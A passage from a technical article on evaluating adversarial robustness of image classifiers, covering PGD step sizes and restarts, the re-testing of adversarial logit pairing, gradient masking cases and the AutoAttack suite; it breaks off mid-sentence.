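They found the cycles only on the surface of the ε-ball. Their explanation is that the attack is often climbing toward a peak just outside the ball. The projection repeatedly returns it to the surface, where it alternates between two points on either side of the best point it can reach. Longer cycles also occur, more often on the small CIFAR images than on ImageNet. In one run on a CIFAR-10 network, the attack entered a two-point cycle after 845 steps, and in another it entered a four-point cycle after 934.

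Their remedy is to store a short numerical fingerprint of each perturbation and stop when one recurs. They tested this on 12 networks from the RobustBench ranking, with a step size of ε/4 and a limit of 1,000 steps. The measured accuracy was exactly the same as without the early stop. On four of the five ImageNet networks, the method saved about 90% of the steps, because half of the surviving images had entered a cycle within 72 to 88 steps. For those images, raising T from 100 to 1,000 adds computation without strengthening the attack. On two CIFAR-100 networks, however, at least half of the surviving images had still not entered a cycle after 1,000 steps.

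A cycle shows only that the attack is stuck, and it might make progress with a different step size. Auto-PGD, a later version of the attack, shortens its steps when progress stalls. The tester can also restart the attack from a new point.

### What restarts add

Suppose that one run from a random starting point finds an adversarial example for a particular image with probability q. The probability that at least one of r independent runs finds one is

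1 − (1 − q)^r

If q, the chance that a single run succeeds, is 50%, at least one of five runs succeeds 97% of the time. If q is 0.1%, even 100 runs produce a success less than 10% of the time, while 10,000 runs almost always do. A few restarts therefore help mainly with images that the attack was already likely to break, and do little for images where only a rare starting point leads to a successful attack.

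The number of such images varies greatly between networks. When Doldo and colleagues let PGD jump to a new random point after each cycle, within a total of 500 steps per image, accuracy on seven CIFAR networks fell by at most 0.34 percentage points. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) reports a much larger drop on an MNIST network trained to give similar class scores to random pairs of images. With 200 steps, PGD reduced its accuracy to 29.1% after one run and 4.1% after 10,000 runs.

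They plotted the final loss of all 10,000 runs for individual images. On some images, the loss rose high enough to guarantee a wrong answer only when the attack began at a good starting point. A tester who ran the attack once would usually have counted those images as robust. However, finding the good starting points can take two million gradient computations for a single image, from 10,000 runs of 200 steps each.

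### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) introduced the training method used for that MNIST network. The method's history is one of the clearest examples of how much a result can depend on the attack's settings.

A network's logits are its raw scores for the classes, before it turns them into probabilities. In adversarial logit pairing (ALP), the trainer makes an adversarial version x′ of each training image x and adds a penalty when the two produce different logits:

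training loss = classification loss + λ × average distance between f(x) and f(x′)

f gives the logits and λ sets the weight of the penalty. Ordinary adversarial training trains the network to put both images in the right class. The penalty adds the information that they are versions of the same picture. Kannan and colleagues also proposed two methods that take less computation and need no adversarial examples. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of random pairs of images, and logit squeezing penalises large logits.

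The main claim for adversarial logit pairing (ALP) was about ImageNet, where nobody had yet trained a network that withstood strong white-box attacks. With a budget of 16/255, the best earlier accuracy under attack was 1.5%. Adversarial training on a mixture of clean and adversarial images raised this to 3.9%, and adding ALP raised it to 27.9%. Clean accuracy was about 72%, so the drop was still large, but 27.9% was much better than earlier results. On MNIST the drop was small, from 98.8% to 96.4%.

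On ImageNet, Kannan and colleagues used several attacks with up to 10 steps of up to 2/255 each. Ten such steps cover 20/255, so the strongest setting could reach the edge of the perturbation budget from the original image, but with little room to change direction. The attacks were targeted, meaning each tried to produce one particular wrong class. A network that resists them may still fail against an attack that accepts any wrong class. Kannan and colleagues warned that they had no proof that true robustness matched their measurements, and that better attacks might follow.

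Within four months, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) published a stronger attack in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, using PGD with more steps. They tested the ImageNet models that Kannan and colleagues had released. Raising the number of steps in the released evaluation code from the default of 20 to 100 lowered accuracy significantly. Engstrom and colleagues then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps. At 16/255, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the models predicted the attacker's chosen wrong class for 98.6% of the images. When the attack could aim for any wrong class, accuracy fell to 0.1%.

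Engstrom and colleagues also tracked the loss at each step of the attack. The attack took longer to succeed on the ALP network than on an undefended one, but it succeeded on both, and at 16/255 both had roughly 0% accuracy. ALP had made adversarial examples slower to find without removing them, and a ten-step test can't distinguish between those two effects.

Kannan and colleagues told Engstrom and colleagues privately that the published figures came from different, unreleased models. The fall from 27.9% to 0.6% therefore doesn't compare two attacks on the same weights.

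Mosbach and colleagues made that comparison. They trained some networks themselves and also tested another released ALP model, which Kannan and colleagues had fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. For each network, they searched over step sizes and numbers of steps before adding restarts. The table shows accuracy on 1,000 test images as the attack became stronger. Within each row, the weights and the budget stay the same.

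| Network | Clean | Default attack | Longer steps and more of them | The same, with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, released ALP model | 72.0% | 31.8% | 10.0% | 3.6% |
| Tiny ImageNet, adversarial training | 41.2% | 25.5% | 19.5% | 16.3% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing | 98.8% | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial training with ALP | 98.3% | 97.2% | 95.3% | 89.9% |
| MNIST, adversarial training | 98.9% | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

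On Tiny ImageNet, the default attack took 10 steps of size 2/255. The longer attack took 400 steps of size 4/255, with 100 restarts in the last column. On MNIST, the attack first took 40 steps of size 0.01, then 200 steps of size about 0.2, and was then run with 10,000 restarts.

The default attack ranked the two Tiny ImageNet networks in the wrong order. It put the ALP model 6.3 points ahead of the adversarially trained one, but under the strongest attack the ALP model was 12.7 points behind. A weak attack can therefore make the worse model look better, as well as inflate every score a little.

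The logit-squeezing network shows that the reach condition isn't sufficient. Forty steps of 0.01 cover 0.4 when the budget is 0.3, yet the default attack missed most of the adversarial examples that the strongest attack found. The better step size was about 0.2, two-thirds of the whole budget. Steps this large might overshoot, but Mosbach and colleagues found many small peaks in the loss around the images, and an attack with short steps can get stuck on the nearest one. They changed α and T together, so the table doesn't show how much each contributed. The last column changes only the restarts, which account for a fall of 34 points.

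The network in the fourth row of the table was trained with the method closest to the one Kannan and colleagues recommended for MNIST, and it held up much better. The default attack lowered its accuracy by only 1.1 points. That small drop was misleading, since the strongest attack lowered it by 8.4, but the network still got nearly 90% of the images right. It beat adversarial training alone by 1.9 points. ALP also helped a little on CIFAR-10. The re-tests show that most of ALP's reported benefit on the larger datasets came from testing with short attacks, not that ALP is worthless.

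Xie and Yuille (2019), in *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, later trained their own ALP network on ImageNet, closely following the original training settings. It had 38.1% accuracy under 10-step PGD and 2.1% under 2,000 steps. This result supports the earlier re-tests because it doesn't depend on which models Kannan and colleagues released. If the 10-step test also used the paper's default step size of 1/255, the attack could move each pixel value by at most 10/255, when the budget allowed 16/255, which might explain part of the gap in accuracy.

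They also found out what had gone wrong in training by changing one setting at a time. Most changes made little difference, but the number of attack steps used to make the training examples mattered a great deal. Under a 2,000-step attack, one version of the network kept 3.3% accuracy when trained on 10-step examples and 23.0% when trained on 30-step examples. Under the 10-step test, the corresponding scores were 47.3% and 48.8%, so a tester would have judged the two networks almost equally robust.

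### Networks on which fixed-step PGD does well

Results from Doldo and colleagues suggest that fixed-step PGD isn't always a weak test, even though it was for ALP. They compared their PGD accuracies for the 12 RobustBench networks with the published results of RobustBench's ensemble of attacks, which takes far more computation. On ImageNet, four of the five accuracies were within 1 percentage point of the ensemble's. The accuracies were within 3 points on CIFAR-10 and within 7 on CIFAR-100. Doldo and colleagues used no random start, and they noted that a step size of ε/4 wasn't the best choice for every network.

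When the attack succeeded, it took a median of only two or three steps on every network. At ε/4 per step, three steps cover at most three quarters of the perturbation budget.

This is good evidence that PGD with a sensible step size can come close to a test that needs much more computation, but the models were a favourable group. They came from a ranking that had already tested them with the ensemble, and they had been trained to be robust by methods that had held up under testing. Few such networks are likely to have a loss surface as uneven as the logit-squeezing network's. The settings were also generous, since 1,000 steps of ε/4 can cover 250 times the budget. An error of 7 points may be tolerable in a rough comparison of models, but it is far too large to support a claim that a model loses only two points of accuracy.

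To judge which kind a new model is, a tester can look at how its accuracy changes as the number of steps grows. Xie and Yuille plotted this from 10 to 2,000 steps for ImageNet networks trained in three ways. Accuracy levelled off for the network trained only on adversarial images and was still 39.2% at 2,000 steps. It was still falling at that point for the two networks trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images, one of which used ALP.

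Mosbach and colleagues recommend a full search over step sizes and numbers of steps, followed by many restarts. This takes less computation than it might seem for a fragile model, because an image that the model misclassifies after three PGD steps needs no further attack. It takes the most computation for a model that seems robust, because nearly every image has to be attacked again in the next round.

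## Can PGD fail even when its parameters look strong?

Even a long PGD search with well-chosen steps fails under gradient masking, because the gradients don't lead to the adversarial examples that exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) studies defences with this problem, which it calls "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design causes it.

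### Shattered, stochastic and vanishing gradients

Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, often because the output of some part of the model changes in jumps. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 doesn't change the code, but just above 0.7 the next zero becomes a one. The slope is zero between jumps and undefined at them, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow.

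The paper that introduced the defence reported 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack written for the encoded values, at a budget of 0.031, or about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 0% with Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), which runs the real model to get its output but replaces the jumps with a ramp when computing the gradient. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack may need more steps, but on average they point in the right direction. For the encoding combined with adversarial training, the original paper reported 80% accuracy. BPDA lowered that to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues list for adversarial training without the encoding.

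Stochastic gradients come from models that behave randomly. One ImageNet defence enlarges each image by a random amount and adds a random border before classifying it. A gradient computed for one placement of the image may be useless for the next. An attacker can overcome this by averaging the gradient over many random draws, a method called Expectation over Transformation. The defence's inventors had dismissed an attack over a larger set of placements as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues used averaging to lower accuracy from 32.8% to 0%, counting an image as broken only if the model got it wrong ten times out of ten.

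Vanishing and exploding gradients arise in very deep computations, where backpropagation multiplies so many factors together that the product can shrink towards zero or grow out of control. The PixelDefend defence uses a generative model to rebuild each image, pixel by pixel, as a more probable image within the ε-ball before classifying it. Differentiating through that process is like differentiating through an extremely deep network.

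The general remedy is to search over a different variable, chosen so that the purification step leaves the resulting images unchanged and the gradient can be computed without it. For PixelDefend, BPDA was enough to reduce accuracy from the reported 46% to 9%.

### What happens when a network is very confident

Gradients can also vanish in a network of ordinary depth. PGD usually tries to raise the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the model gives to the correct class y. The probabilities come from the logits z:

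p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The gradient of the loss with respect to the image is then

∇ₓ loss = −(1 − p_y) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇ₓ z_i

As p_y approaches 1, the factor 1 − p_y approaches 0. The probability of every wrong class also approaches 0, because the probabilities add up to 1. The whole gradient therefore shrinks towards 0.

With only two classes, the formula simplifies to

∇ₓ loss = p_wrong × (∇ₓ z_wrong − ∇ₓ z_right)

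The bracket determines which way each pixel should move, and p_wrong affects only the size of the gradient. In exact arithmetic, the shrinking would do no harm because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, so even a gradient of 10⁻³⁰ is enough to move a pixel. But computers store numbers with limited precision, and they round p_wrong to 0 if it is too small to store. The gradient is then 0 and so is its sign, so the pixel doesn't move.

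Yu and Xu calculated in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors* that the computed gradient becomes exactly zero when the highest logit exceeds the second highest by about 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single precision or 744.44 in double precision. The attack then causes no drop in accuracy.

Croce and Hein showed the effect of logit scale on PGD by dividing one CIFAR-10 model's logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. They attacked each version with 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 test images at a budget of 0.031. Dividing every logit by the same positive number doesn't change which is highest, so all four versions gave the same answer to every input and had the same true robust accuracy, but PGD's estimate of it changed. With the original logits, almost every entry in the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Rescaling alone made the estimate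 much more accurate.

Measurements by Yu and Xu explain why. The gap between this model's two highest logits was typically in the thousands or more. Dividing a gap of 10,000 by 10 leaves 1,000, which is still above the single-precision limit, but dividing it by 1,000 leaves 10, which is below the limit. Switching to double precision would not have been enough, because its limit is about 744.

Conversely, multiplying an undefended network's logits by 1,000 could make it look robust under PGD without changing any of its answers. A loss based on differences between logits avoids the exponentials that cause the gradient to round to zero.

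Extreme confidence explains only some of the overestimates. Yu and Xu also examined two defended networks whose gaps never exceeded 10. They attribute PGD's weakness on such networks partly to smaller rounding errors and acknowledge that there are other causes.

### Ballots that look impossible to attack

Gradient masking can occur even in models without a defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary classifiers to tell filled bubbles from empty ones on scanned ballots. They wanted to know whether a dishonest printing company could print bubbles that look empty but count as votes. Standard attacks failed against several of their networks because the gradients were zero. As far as they know, nobody had reported gradient masking in undefended models before.

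The researchers traced the calculation by hand for two similar-looking images of the same class to see why some gradients were zero. For one image, the network produced logits of 49.218 and −48.582. The probability of the wrong class should have been about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴³, but the computer returned 0, which made the gradient 0 too. The gap of 97.8 between the logits is slightly below the single-precision limit of 103.28, but that limit assumes that the computer keeps numbers too small to store at full accuracy. For the other image, the logits were 18.516 and −18.059. The probability of the wrong class was about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁶, which was large enough to store, so the gradient was not zero.

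The table shows results for two versions of ResNet-20. One was trained only on clearly filled and empty bubbles, and the other was also trained on ambiguous marks. Mahmood and colleagues attacked each with Auto-PGD, using first the cross-entropy loss and then the difference between the two logits. The figures are accuracies on 1,000 images that the network had classified correctly before the attack.

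| Training images | Loss used in the attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear marks | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear marks | Logit difference | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Clear and ambiguous marks | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 30.4% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| Clear and ambiguous marks | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

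A budget of 255/255 lets the attacker replace an empty bubble with a filled one, so an accuracy of 100% at that budget can only mean that the search failed. The third row can't show true robust accuracy either, because accuracy rises from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grows.

However, masking doesn't prove that a model is fragile. At 8/255, the network trained on clear marks kept 100% accuracy under both losses, so the zero drop under the cross-entropy attack may have been correct at this budget, even though the attack was broken.

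A random start can move the search away from a point where the gradient is zero, but Mahmood and colleagues warn that the gradient may be zero at the next point too. In a separate 20-step PGD test, this network's gradient was zero at the first step on all 1,000 images of clear marks.

### Models with flat surfaces

Rounding erased a small but real slope in the ballot networks, but some models have no slope to begin with. XGBoost, a popular method for tabular data, adds up the outputs of many decision trees, each of which sorts inputs by yes-or-no questions such as whether a web address is longer than some threshold. The output is constant between thresholds and jumps at each one.

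PGD can't run on such a model, so Rajhans and Khawarev used attacks that need only its outputs. One, ZOO, estimates the gradient by changing one feature slightly and measuring how the loss changes. Another, Square Attack, makes random changes and keeps those that raise the loss.

On phishing data, XGBoost had a clean accuracy of 0.981. Its Robustness Index (average accuracy across the budgets) was 0.980 under ZOO and 0.362 under Square Attack. ZOO did almost no damage even though, by the paper's formula, it made 980 queries per input at each budget, compared with 150 for Square Attack.

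They then tested whether ZOO needed a longer search. On a smaller sample, XGBoost's index stayed at 0.920 with 20, 50, 100 and 200 steps. Over the same range, the index for a random forest, which averages its trees and has a smoother surface, fell from 0.843 to 0.820, so the extra steps helped the attack slightly where there was a slope to measure. On network-traffic data, the masking was only partial. XGBoost's clean accuracy was 0.974, and ZOO lowered its index to 0.886, while Square Attack lowered it to 0.299.

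These are single runs on a few hundred inputs, but the gap of 0.618 on the phishing data is too large to be explained by sampling. The result applies to PGD too because both attacks use the local slope to determine each step. ZOO estimates the slope and PGD computes it exactly, but in a flat region the exact slope is zero. Thermometer encoding causes the same problem in a neural network.

### Networks that resist FGSM and fail under PGD

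Adversarial training can also produce masking by accident. Training on PGD examples is slow, so researchers have tried using one-step FGSM examples to save time. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network this way at a budget of 8/255. The network had 85.18% clean accuracy but 0.00% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked a similar network during training and found that the failure was sudden. Around the 23rd pass through the data, the network's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while its accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. The 86.7% is about as high as the clean accuracy of Wong and colleagues' network, so a tester who used only FGSM would have seen almost no drop.

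Wong and colleagues named this collapse "catastrophic overfitting". *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes it as a form of gradient masking. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) calls it overfitting to the weaker attack and reports that it also happens with a one-step attack other than FGSM.

FGSM would find the worst change in the ε-ball if the loss were linear there. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured how close a network's loss is to linear by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point in the ε-ball around it. When the network collapsed, the two gradients no longer pointed in similar directions. FGSM's single large step then missed adversarial examples that PGD's smaller steps still found.

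Wong and colleagues suggested instead that the collapse comes from a lack of variety in the training perturbations. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget, so the network never trains on smaller changes. Starting FGSM from a random point seemed to confirm this, because accuracy under PGD rose from 0.00% to 44.01%.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by pushing every pixel in PGD examples to the edge of its range before training on them. The resulting network had 50.64% accuracy under attack, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so variety was not essential. They argue that a random start helps mainly by making the average change smaller, which keeps FGSM in a region where the gradient is more reliable. The random start also stopped working at larger budgets, with accuracy under PGD at 0% again at 10/255. A training penalty that kept the gradients aligned prevented the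 collapse, which is good evidence for their explanation.

PGD easily exposes this kind of masking. Wong and colleagues could detect the collapse with five steps on a single batch of training images. But the collapse shows that training against an attack can ruin the gradients the attack relies on without removing the adversarial examples, and this can happen with PGD too. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a literature review, cites later work that found masking in networks trained with TRADES under certain settings.

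### Two compression defences

In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested a milder form of purification. Their defences compress and reconstruct each image before classification, in the hope of removing adversarial changes. They attacked several compressors in front of the same ImageNet classifier, with a budget of 4/255 and ten PGD steps unless otherwise stated.

With a learned compressor called Hyperprior, accuracy was 78.73% on clean images and 78.84% under a PGD attack with complete access to this defence. Räber and colleagues then trained a second network to imitate the compressor and used its gradients in place of the compressor's, while still running the real compressor to get the output. This attack lowered accuracy to 0.98%. Even an attack that used only the classifier's gradients lowered it to 48.76%.

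More steps did not help the attack. On 5,000 images, 400 steps of ordinary PGD left accuracy at 78.92%. When Räber and colleagues replaced the gradient through the compressor with random numbers, accuracy was 79.22%, so the real gradient was hardly more useful than noise.

Another compressor, CRDR, has a setting that fills in realistic detail, such as plausible leaves where compression has removed the original texture. With this setting, it held up much better against adaptive attacks. PGD lowered accuracy from 61.72% on clean images to 35.88%, and the best attack tailored to the defence lowered it only slightly further, to 34.50%. Gradients from the imitation network were less effective than the real ones, leaving accuracy at 47.62%. This is the opposite of the Hyperprior result and suggests that CRDR's own gradients do lead to adversarial examples.

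But those attacks took only ten steps. On 5,000 images, PGD lowered CRDR's accuracy to 36.10% with 10 steps, 20.84% with 100 and 19.22% with 400. Increasing the steps from 10 to 400 removed nearly half of the remaining accuracy, although accuracy fell only slightly between 100 and 400 steps.

The evidence only partly supports Räber and colleagues' conclusion that realism, not masking, makes such defences hard to attack. CRDR did better with realistic detail than without it, but its loss surface was still much more uneven than the plain classifier's, and they concede that there may be some masking. Another realistic compressor, HiFiC, kept only 11.83% accuracy under ten-step PGD.

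The two defences needed different treatment because running PGD for more steps doesn't make its gradients more useful. If the gradient is zero everywhere the search goes, PGD stays where it is, however many steps it takes. If the gradient is no better than noise, PGD moves at random, and extra steps only test a few more points in the enormous box of allowed perturbations. Restarts help only if some of the starting points have useful gradients.

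The attacker had to change the source of the gradient to find Hyperprior's adversarial examples. A tester who varied only the step size, the number of steps and the number of restarts could have seen accuracy stay near 79%, ruled out weak parameters, and wrongly concluded that the model was robust.

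## Does a parameter-free set of attacks settle the question?

Many of the misleading results so far came from a tester's choice of step size, loss or attack. Croce and Hein tried to remove those choices with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that run with the same settings on every model. An image counts as correctly classified only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four. AutoAttack is now the usual test for robust image classifiers, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) still describes it as the standard tool of the RobustBench ranking. Two of AutoAttack's four attacks are versions of Auto-PGD, a modified PGD.

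### How Auto-PGD sets its step size

Auto-PGD starts with very large steps and shortens them when progress stalls, so the tester chooses only the number of steps, which is 100 in AutoAttack.

The first step size is 2ε, the full width of the ε-ball. With a budget of 8/255, a single step can move a pixel with an original value of 100 from 92 to 108.

Steps this large could make the search swing back and forth, so Auto-PGD adds momentum, which carries over part of the previous move. It works out the point u(t+1) that ordinary PGD would reach with the current step size, and then moves to

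x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + 0.75 · (u(t+1) − x(t)) + 0.25 · (x(t) − x(t−1)) )

Suppose the pixel went from 100 to 108 on the first step and its gradient is now negative. Ordinary PGD would send it to 92, a change of −16. Auto-PGD changes it by 0.75 × (−16) + 0.25 × 8 = −10, which takes it to 98.

At certain checkpoints the attack decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 steps, these come after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

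- The loss rose in fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint.
- The attack didn't halve the step size at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

Whenever Auto-PGD halves its step size, it returns to the point with the highest loss so far, because shorter steps explore a smaller region and should start from the best point found.

The two conditions detect different kinds of loop. If the search alternates between two points, the loss rises in only about half the steps, so the first condition applies. In a five-step loop, the loss might rise four times and then fall back to where it began. That passes the 75% test, but the highest loss found so far doesn't increase, so the second condition applies instead. Doldo and colleagues found that fixed-step PGD can stay in loops like these indefinitely.

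The checkpoints also depend on the length of the run. The first comes after 6 steps in a run of 25 and after 220 steps in a run of 1,000, so a longer run spends more steps exploring the whole box before it settles on one part of it.

Croce and Hein compared this scheme with PGD at seven fixed step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100. They ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on adversarially trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. Even steps of ε/100 add up to 10ε over 1,000 steps, so every version could reach any point in the box. At all seven step sizes, the loss levelled off below Auto-PGD's final value, usually after a few steps. Auto-PGD reached a higher loss at every run length they tried, from 25 steps to 1,000, and almost always left a lower accuracy. Readers can therefore infer little about an attack's strength from the fact that it used 1,000 steps.

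### A loss that ignores the scale of the logits

One of AutoAttack's two versions of Auto-PGD raises the cross-entropy loss, and the other raises the difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss. In its basic form, the DLR loss is

DLR = −(z_y − highest wrong logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_y is the logit of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. Suppose a picture of a cat gets logits of 9 for "cat", 5 for "truck" and 1 for "dog". The loss is −(9 − 5)/(9 − 1) = −0.5.

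Adding 100 to every logit changes neither difference, so the loss is still −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 1,000 gives −4,000/8,000, which is −0.5 again. For any positive a and any b, replacing each logit z with az + b gives

−(a·z_y + b − a·z_wrong − b) / (a·z₍₁₎ + b − a·z₍₃₎ − b) = −a(z_y − z_wrong) / a(z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

where z_wrong is the highest wrong logit. The a cancels, which leaves the original loss.

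Adding the same constant to every logit leaves cross-entropy unchanged, but rescaling the logits changes it, which is why PGD failed on a network with very large logits. The difference between two logits also changes with scale, and Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradients too.

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the DLR loss. It takes the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the original image and makes a separate run at each. For a target class t, the loss is

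targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

The denominator has to change because, with the original one, the top and bottom of the fraction would both equal z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ whenever the correct class ranks first and the target ranks third. The loss would then be −1 for every such image, and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

### The loss mattered more than the step size

Croce and Hein measured both changes on 43 networks designed to resist such attacks. They ran six versions of PGD, using step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, each with and without momentum. Every attack had 100 steps and five restarts.

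Auto-PGD left a lower accuracy than the best of the six versions on 32 of the 43 networks with cross-entropy, on 37 with the plain logit difference, and on 35 with DLR. The comparison is demanding because a tester wouldn't know in advance which of the six would work best on a new model.

The table gives the average attacked accuracy over all 43 networks. The PGD column uses PGD with momentum and a step size of ε/4, the version that most often did best.

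| Loss | PGD, fixed step size | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Logit difference | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Automating the step size lowered average accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Replacing cross-entropy with DLR or the plain logit difference lowered it by 4.4 to 5.5 points. These two losses gave similar averages, but DLR was more dependable. On individual networks, the logit difference left accuracy up to 21 points higher than DLR did, and at most 5 points lower.

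For some networks, the effect was much larger than the averages suggest. One of the CIFAR-10 networks had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. With the cross-entropy loss, all six versions of PGD and Auto-PGD left it at 78.94%, a drop of 2.4 points. When Croce and Hein switched the PGD version in the table to the logit difference and changed nothing else, accuracy fell to 40.21%. This is the network with the very large logits, so no choice of step size would have helped the cross-entropy attacks.

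Auto-PGD also did worse than ordinary PGD on some networks, mainly those where PGD worked best with the extreme step size of 2ε. Croce and Hein suspect these networks have masked gradients, and that PGD with such large steps works as a kind of informed random search.

### Four attacks with different weaknesses

The other two attacks in AutoAttack are older. The fast adaptive boundary attack (FAB) searches for the smallest change to the input that succeeds. It treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as if it were flat, and uses the gradients of the logits to move towards it. FAB doesn't use the cross-entropy loss, so it avoids that loss's rounding problem.

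Square Attack relies on random changes, so it can find adversarial examples where gradients are useless, as it did for XGBoost. In AutoAttack, it queries the model up to 5,000 times per image.

The table shows how five CIFAR-10 networks performed against each attack in the set, with a perturbation budget of about 8/255. The two middle columns are the versions of Auto-PGD.

| Network | Clean | Cross-entropy | Targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
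|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Very large logits | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
| Output that changes in jumps | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Regularised gradients | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Alternative training loss | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |

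On the adversarially trained network, the three attacks that use gradients give accuracies within half a percentage point of each other, and combining all four attacks lowers accuracy by another 0.24 points. This fits the earlier finding that fixed-step PGD often does nearly as well as the ensemble on such networks. On the other four networks, a tester who relied on the wrong attack alone would have been badly misled. FAB didn't break any images on the network whose output changes in jumps, and Square Attack left 71.43% accuracy on a network whose true accuracy is at most 0.26%.

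The targeted DLR attack was the most reliable of the attacks in AutoAttack. Across 49 deterministic networks, accuracy under this attack was never more than 12 points above accuracy under whichever attack in the set was strongest on that network. The largest gap was 59 points for FAB, 70 for Square Attack and 89 for the cross-entropy attack. AutoAttack was also tested on over 50 published models, and in nearly every case it gave a lower accuracy than the original paper had reported.

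*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a broad comparison of image classifiers, reports that AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10%. A small drop under AutoAttack is therefore much better evidence of robustness than a small drop under one PGD run, because far fewer fragile models would pass.

### Choices that still matter

AutoAttack has no settings to tune, but the tester still chooses the perturbation budget. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) runs it at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) also varies the budget.

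The standard version also doesn't suit every classifier. The DLR formula uses the third-largest logit, and the targeted form uses the fourth-largest as well. A tester therefore couldn't use the targeted loss unchanged on the ballot networks, which have two classes, or on the brain-tumour networks, which have three.

The fixed amount of search can also be too small. When Croce and Hein ran Square Attack with twice the queries and 10 restarts on the network whose output changes in jumps, accuracy fell from 20.44% to 8.0%, although they measured the 8.0% on only 500 images.

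A more basic limit is that AutoAttack doesn't adapt to the defence. Its gradient-based attacks take gradients from the model as it is. Räber and colleagues broke the Hyperprior defence by training a second network to imitate an image compressor, which no attack in the suite would do. Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the "minimal test for any new defense" and don't present it as the ultimate attack.

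*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training* argues that masked gradients are unlikely to have inflated its results, because Square Attack doesn't need gradients. That is somewhat reassuring, but Square Attack is often much weaker than a good gradient attack. If AutoAttack's other three attacks had failed on the network with regularised gradients, it would have reported about 71% accuracy for a model whose robust accuracy is close to zero.

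Models with random outputs need a different version of the suite. For these, Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step and left out FAB, because it returns points so close to the decision boundary that a small random variation can undo the attack. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain that the default code decides whether an attack has succeeded from a single evaluation of the model. In their modified version, *AutoAttackFix*, they changed how the code selects adversarial examples to account for the randomness.

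Testers sometimes bring back the choices that AutoAttack was meant to remove, usually to save time. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) leaves out FAB, cuts the number of steps from 100 to 40 and attacks only a quarter of the test images. It argues that attacks on vulnerable images usually succeed early, and that extra steps make little difference to the rest. This is true of many adversarially trained networks, but it was badly wrong for adversarial logit pairing, so a tester can't assume that it holds for a new defence before testing that defence.

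### The same attack in different libraries

The results of a fixed set of attacks also depend on the code that runs them. In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on nine CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They took the code from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors, nearly always kept the default settings, and limited every attack to 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, or about 1,000 steps.

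To score the attacks, they recorded the smallest successful change that any attack found for each image. These changes give the lowest known curve of accuracy against ε. An attack's "optimality" depends on how close its own curve comes to that one:

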